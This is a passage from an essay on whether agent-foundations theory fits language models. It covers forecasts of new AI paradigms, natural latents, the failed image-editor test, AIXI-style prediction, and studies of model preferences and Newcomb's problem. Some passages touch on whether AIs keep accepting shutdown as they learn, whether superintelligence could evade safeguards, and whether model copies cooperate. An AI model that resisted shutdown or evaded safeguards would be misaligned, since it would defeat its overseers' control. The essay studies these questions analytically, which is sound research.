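Like Benson-Tilsen, he thinks language models get nearly all their ability from human text, which cannot take them far past what people already know. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but a language model trained on text without grammar would not.

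Byrnes guesses that brain-like AI is 5 to 25 years away. He expects that a single gaming graphics card could train it to human level. He thinks that once it does anything impressive, 30 person-years of further work, or less, could turn it into a superintelligence.

An obvious objection is that companies have spent billions of dollars on AI and would have found such a method by now. Byrnes replied in 2025 that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. Researchers used AI to prove it in November 2026. His point still holds, since a valuable discovery can go unmade for a long time before someone makes it. But the proof counts against his expectation that language models would help the search for a new paradigm only as much as a programming library or a search engine does. AI that can settle a question from 1859 may also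 help find a new way of learning, perhaps sooner than he expects.

The proofs of 2026 also show that AI can go well beyond human knowledge, at least where a computer can check the answers. As early as March, the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Byrnes still held his view in June 2026. He compared language models to chess programs, which keep getting much stronger but will never take over the world. Models could likewise keep improving at mathematics while remaining bad at other things that matter. His test is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. Solving any number of conjectures would not show that an AI can do this, so mathematical progress weakens his case but does not refute it.

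Learning on the job is one ability language models may lack. To update a model, developers have to retrain it on the old material as well as the new. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes.

Needing a new paradigm would not by itself put powerful AI far away. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asks how large the change has to be. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, thinks the first AGIs may still use deep learning. Gary Marcus, another critic, expects them to combine it with something else. Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which a thing that has lasted some time will probably last about as long again. If the last advance of a given size came *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is t/(a +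 t). The first two rows below are his, and the third applies the rule to a smaller advance on his list:

| Size of advance | Last one | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 2010 | 5 years | 16 years |
| The transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2024 | 8 months | 2 years |

The rule uses only dates, so its answer depends heavily on which advances one counts. It is more useful as a warning against confidence than as a forecast. Alexander adds that companies will not risk a new method while language models still improve with more computing power, as they have so far. The systems that matter in the next three years will therefore probably come from deep learning, but nobody can say whether that will hold over fifteen years.

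A new paradigm might not help the theory much. Alexander's rule gives about a 62% chance of another advance as large as the transformer within fifteen years. For that to raise f from 0.3 to 0.6, the theory would need about a 78% chance of fitting whatever came next. The arguments for a new paradigm don't support a figure that high, and if LeCun is right, the next paradigm may still be a form of deep learning.

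The theory might fit even brain-like AI badly. Byrnes thinks that people's wants come from innate drives, which often conflict. A hunger striker wants both food and freedom, and may arrange things in advance so that he cannot give in. In the terms of Demski and colleagues, his earlier moments do not trust his later ones. An AI built the same way could be just as divided, and theorems about agents that never want to modify themselves would not describe it.

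Byrnes agrees with the theorists that safety work has to start early. He expects that by the time brain-like AI could help with alignment research, turning such AI into a superintelligence would be easier than aligning it, so he has little hope of handing the research off to it. But his own slow work is on understanding the brain.

### New behaviour from the same architecture

Whether a system is an agent depends on how it chooses its actions, not on whether it was built with transformers or gradient descent, so a system can become more of an agent while its architecture stays the same.

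The chatbots of 2022 answered a message and stopped. By 2026, AI systems were working on research problems for days, trying one approach after another, and most of them still used the transformer. Developers achieved this largely by changing the training, for example by rewarding models for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. Someone who judged in 2022 that a theory of agents had nothing to do with language models would need to reconsider, even though no new paradigm has arrived.

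Models that kept learning after their release would be closer still to the systems the theory describes. Each task would change the system a little, and its developers would want to know whether a property such as accepting shutdown survived all the changes. Byrnes notes that tests before release would also be less informative, because a system could fail to understand something during the test and work it out later. This is close to the tiling problem, but the existing theorems do not cover it because they are about whether an agent would choose to modify itself, and ordinary learning changes a system regardless of what it chooses.

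### Whether agency has a simple theory

A theory of ideal agents should arguably hold for any capable agent, however people build it. Suppose a system prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for each swap to something it prefers. A trader can keep offering it these swaps until its money runs out. A system that is good at achieving its goals should not have such preferences. If it meets some further conditions, it will behave as if it were maximising the expected value of something. Systems with very different designs might therefore become more alike as they become more capable.

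Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, compares the field to the theory of computation. In 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, Alan Turing proved that no computer can solve certain problems. His results apply to both valves and silicon chips. A critic in the discussion replied that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory, and that people have tried and failed to formalise many other ideas.

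Richard Ngo gave this doubt its best-known form in 2018. He asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but it has no simple formula, because it depends on nearly everything about an organism and its surroundings. Ngo called the belief that intelligence resembles momentum "realism about rationality", and he did not share it. Human minds and neural networks are messy, and he thought a much smarter mind might be too, in which case describing it in terms of beliefs and goals would leave out a great deal.

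One reader replied with a story about early astronomers. Some insist that planets move in circles, while others say nature is too complicated for any simple rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but the people who eventually find the answer will be its intellectual descendants. Ngo accepted this for planets but thought it would be bad advice for someone studying what makes people happy or companies succeed, because they could spend years on elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications.

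Ngo, the best-known advocate of this doubt, has since changed his mind. In the discussion of Altair's post, he wrote that he now held something very close to the view he had doubted, and that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. But his reasons for doubt were good, and nobody has yet produced the simple theory that would answer them.

Even if such a theory existed, it might not describe the first dangerous systems. Nate Soares, whom the critic of Altair's post quotes, expects the first minds that people build to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. Their behaviour would depend on how they resolved their own contradictions over time. People would need to know what such a mind would do first, but a theory of ideal agents might describe only what it would eventually become.

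Training also differs from ideal reasoning in ways that greater capability may not remove. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* mentions a problem that shows this. Suppose each input is a row of 100 zeros and ones, and the right answer depends on whether the number of ones in 50 secret positions is odd or even. An ideal reasoner considering every possible set of positions could find the right one after a little over 100 examples, because each example rules out about half of the remaining sets. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, but a network that has found 49 of the positions predicts the answer no better than one that has found none. The steps therefore have nothing to guide them, and training could take impractically long. What a network learns depends on whether it can learn the parts of a problem one at a time, which a theory that considers only ideal learners leaves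 out.

### The exchange over Collier's review

A theory that leaves out how people build AI is hard to refute with facts about their methods. This became the subject of a dispute in September 2025, when the magazine *Asterisk* reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Collier, in *More Was Possible*, objects that the technology has changed completely since 2008 while MIRI's conclusions have not. Yudkowsky was then imagining hand-written programs, and for years he was highly sceptical of neural networks. The book she reviews is about neural networks and reaches the same conclusions. For instance, it argues that AI will have alien values because developers grow it instead of designing it. But Collier points out that Yudkowsky already expected alien values in 2006, when he assumed people would design AI. She thinks growing AI from human text might even make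 its values less alien.

She expected MIRI to answer that the dangers of superintelligence do not depend on any architecture, and asked why the book then spends so long on one. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, enthusiastically agreed with the first point in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He said the book discusses language models because readers know them, and because the way they work shows how little their developers understand. He also said that MIRI's view had changed. Yudkowsky once worried about an AI that cared about love and happiness but not about music or freedom. He now expects a cruder failure, in which an AI's goals look roughly right on the training examples but the outcomes it most prefers are far from anything its developers wanted.

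Duncan Sabien, also of MIRI, later wrote that the choice between hand-written programs and deep learning had never been decisive for Yudkowsky. People can predict that Stockfish, a very strong chess program, will beat them without being able to predict its moves. Sabien's one exception was that some architectures might make reliable alignment possible.

That exception matters for agent foundations because the danger could be much the same with every architecture while the remedy depended heavily on which one people used. This would explain why MIRI spent years from 2017 looking for foundations other than gradient descent, which would have made little sense if architecture did not matter. The argument for danger could then be right even if the theorems were useless for neural networks. Collier's complaint is a stronger objection to MIRI's certainty than to the theory, but anyone who says the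 theory fits every architecture has to name some other observation that could prove it wrong.

Collier also answered Harms in the comments. She was not persuaded that a sufficiently intelligent system could get around any safeguard, because she thought this depended on the details of the system and the safeguard. If so, general theory cannot replace the study of real systems.

### Natural latents and the image editor

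Some theorists have little to test so far. Altair wrote in 2025 that he found it hard to think of experiments relevant to his current work. A critic objected that language models are easy to experiment on and that people are partly agents too, so a theory of agency should apply to both. Altair replied that after more than three years he did not yet have a theory with claims strong enough to check, though he wants one that makes testable predictions about current systems.

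Wentworth and David Lorell have got further, with a concept they call a natural latent. A latent is something that a model uses to explain what it observes without observing it directly. Take two well-separated parts of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call the temperature a natural latent because it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows the temperature, the detailed state of one part gives no further information about the other.
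- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out the temperature.

Suppose Alice thinks in terms of temperature and Bob uses some other concept that also explains everything the two parts have in common. The parts have temperature in common, so Bob's concept must contain it, and Alice can translate her concept into his. To guarantee that she can translate it, Alice needs a concept that she can work out from either part alone, because Bob might use the full state of either part as his concept.

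The result also holds approximately when its conditions are approximately met. If someone flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000, the same side will almost always come up more often in both, unless the coin is nearly fair, so knowing the coin's bias is nearly enough to know which side that will be.

If an AI's important concepts are natural latents, people could translate them without knowing how the AI works. The theorem does not show that an AI's concepts are natural latents. It assumes that two observers make the same predictions about the things in question, and that each observer's concept fully explains how those things are related. One reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* accepted that natural concepts exist but doubted that they include love and humour, because these may depend on having a human mind. Love and humour would be some of the most important concepts to get right.

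Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that different minds share concepts. Babies learn words from a few examples, and engineers have merged parts of separately trained networks. These facts are encouraging, but people knew them before the theory existed, and other theories would explain them equally well.

The image editor was an attempt to apply the theory to a trained network. For three or four months in late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell worked with an existing image-generating network. They wanted to find natural latents inside it and change them, hoping each change would alter something a person would recognise, such as the position of someone's head. To save time, they chose the easiest and crudest method at every step.

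The editor did not work very well, and they later called the project a major mistake because it taught them so little. An earlier experiment on a small network that handled pictures of handwritten digits had seemed to succeed. Wentworth later explained that the two results were about equally good, but in the earlier experiment he had been satisfied if anything in the picture moved naturally, while with the editor he wanted to move one particular person's head.

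This was meant to test the theory, but it was a poor test. There was no numerical prediction to check the editor's results against, and so many shortcuts were taken that the failure could have come from the theory, the approximations or the choice of network. A better test would have had people judge edits to natural latents against edits to features found by a standard method, without knowing which were which. Several weeks of applying natural latents to fluid flow, where the theory should be easier to check, also produced nothing notable.

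*The Plan − 2025 Update* proposes a stronger test, which is to train networks of different designs on pictures or video of the physical world and look for things they all represent. If the theory is right, networks with little in common should arrive at many of the same quantities, and those quantities should meet the two conditions. If the networks represented the same scenes just as accurately with quantities that did not translate from one network to another, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Wentworth spent several months of 2026 mostly on experiments with trained networks, for which an AI now writes his code. But the theory is less specific about the form information should take in a network than about what information should be there, so it's hard to know where in the network to look.

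### Ideal prediction in real networks

Cole Wyeth, who proved some of the results about AIXI, has made a prediction about language models that follows more directly from theory. AIXI learns by Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no real computer can carry out in full. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

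Wyeth predicted that language models would do reasonably well at this kind of prediction from examples in the prompt, without any special training. In the discussion of Altair's post, he reported that they apparently do. He added that Peter Bloem had found that training a model on data of this kind first makes it better at predicting text.

Wyeth's prediction is a real but weak test of the theory. The models could have failed, but anyone who thought language models were good at finding patterns would have guessed something similar, and "reasonably well" is a vague standard. Wyeth himself calls the connection very loose. The prediction also concerns only how a system learns. AIXI includes a rule for choosing actions as well, and a network could predict very well without pursuing any goal.

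### Coherent preferences and Newcomb's problem

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for signs of goals in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money, and repeatedly asked language models which of two they preferred. They then checked how well a single scale of value explained the answers. The fit was better in larger models, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of preferences among three outcomes were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A). Random answers would be circular a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular.

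If the argument about the trader and the penny is right, more capable systems should have more coherent preferences, and the study found that they do. But larger models also answer questions about history and grammar more consistently, and that isn't evidence that they have goals. A model that had only learned to report typical human opinions might pass the same test. Stronger evidence would be models giving something up to get the outcomes they rated highly. When the researchers asked open-ended questions instead, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest estimated value a little over 60% of the time, so the scale predicted their choices much less reliably there. The study therefore tests the theory's description against what models say, and only partly against how they act.

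Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) wrote questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases, including some in which an AI deals with a copy of itself. Decision theorists agree on the answers to some questions and disagree on others. Models that did better on the uncontroversial questions tended to give answers closer to evidential decision theory on the disputed ones.

This is useful to know, because copies of a model may cooperate more easily if each treats its own choice as evidence of what the others will do. But it doesn't test a theory of agents, because none of the disputed theories predicts which side a language model will take. The models were trained on decades of human arguments about these puzzles, and their answers may mainly reflect which arguments were most common or most persuasive.

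An experiment could test one prediction of tiling theory, that a causal decision theorist would want its successor to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor has not yet examined that successor. An experimenter could pick a model that reliably takes both boxes and ask it to write instructions for successors. Some successors would face a predictor that examines them later, and others would face one that has already examined the original model. If the model reasons causally, it should tell only the first group to take one box. The experimenter would have to disguise the puzzle so that the model could not just repeat what it had read. If the model gave every successor the same instructions, its answers about Newcomb's problem would be a poor guide to how it designs other systems, which is the behavior a theory of tiling would have to describe.
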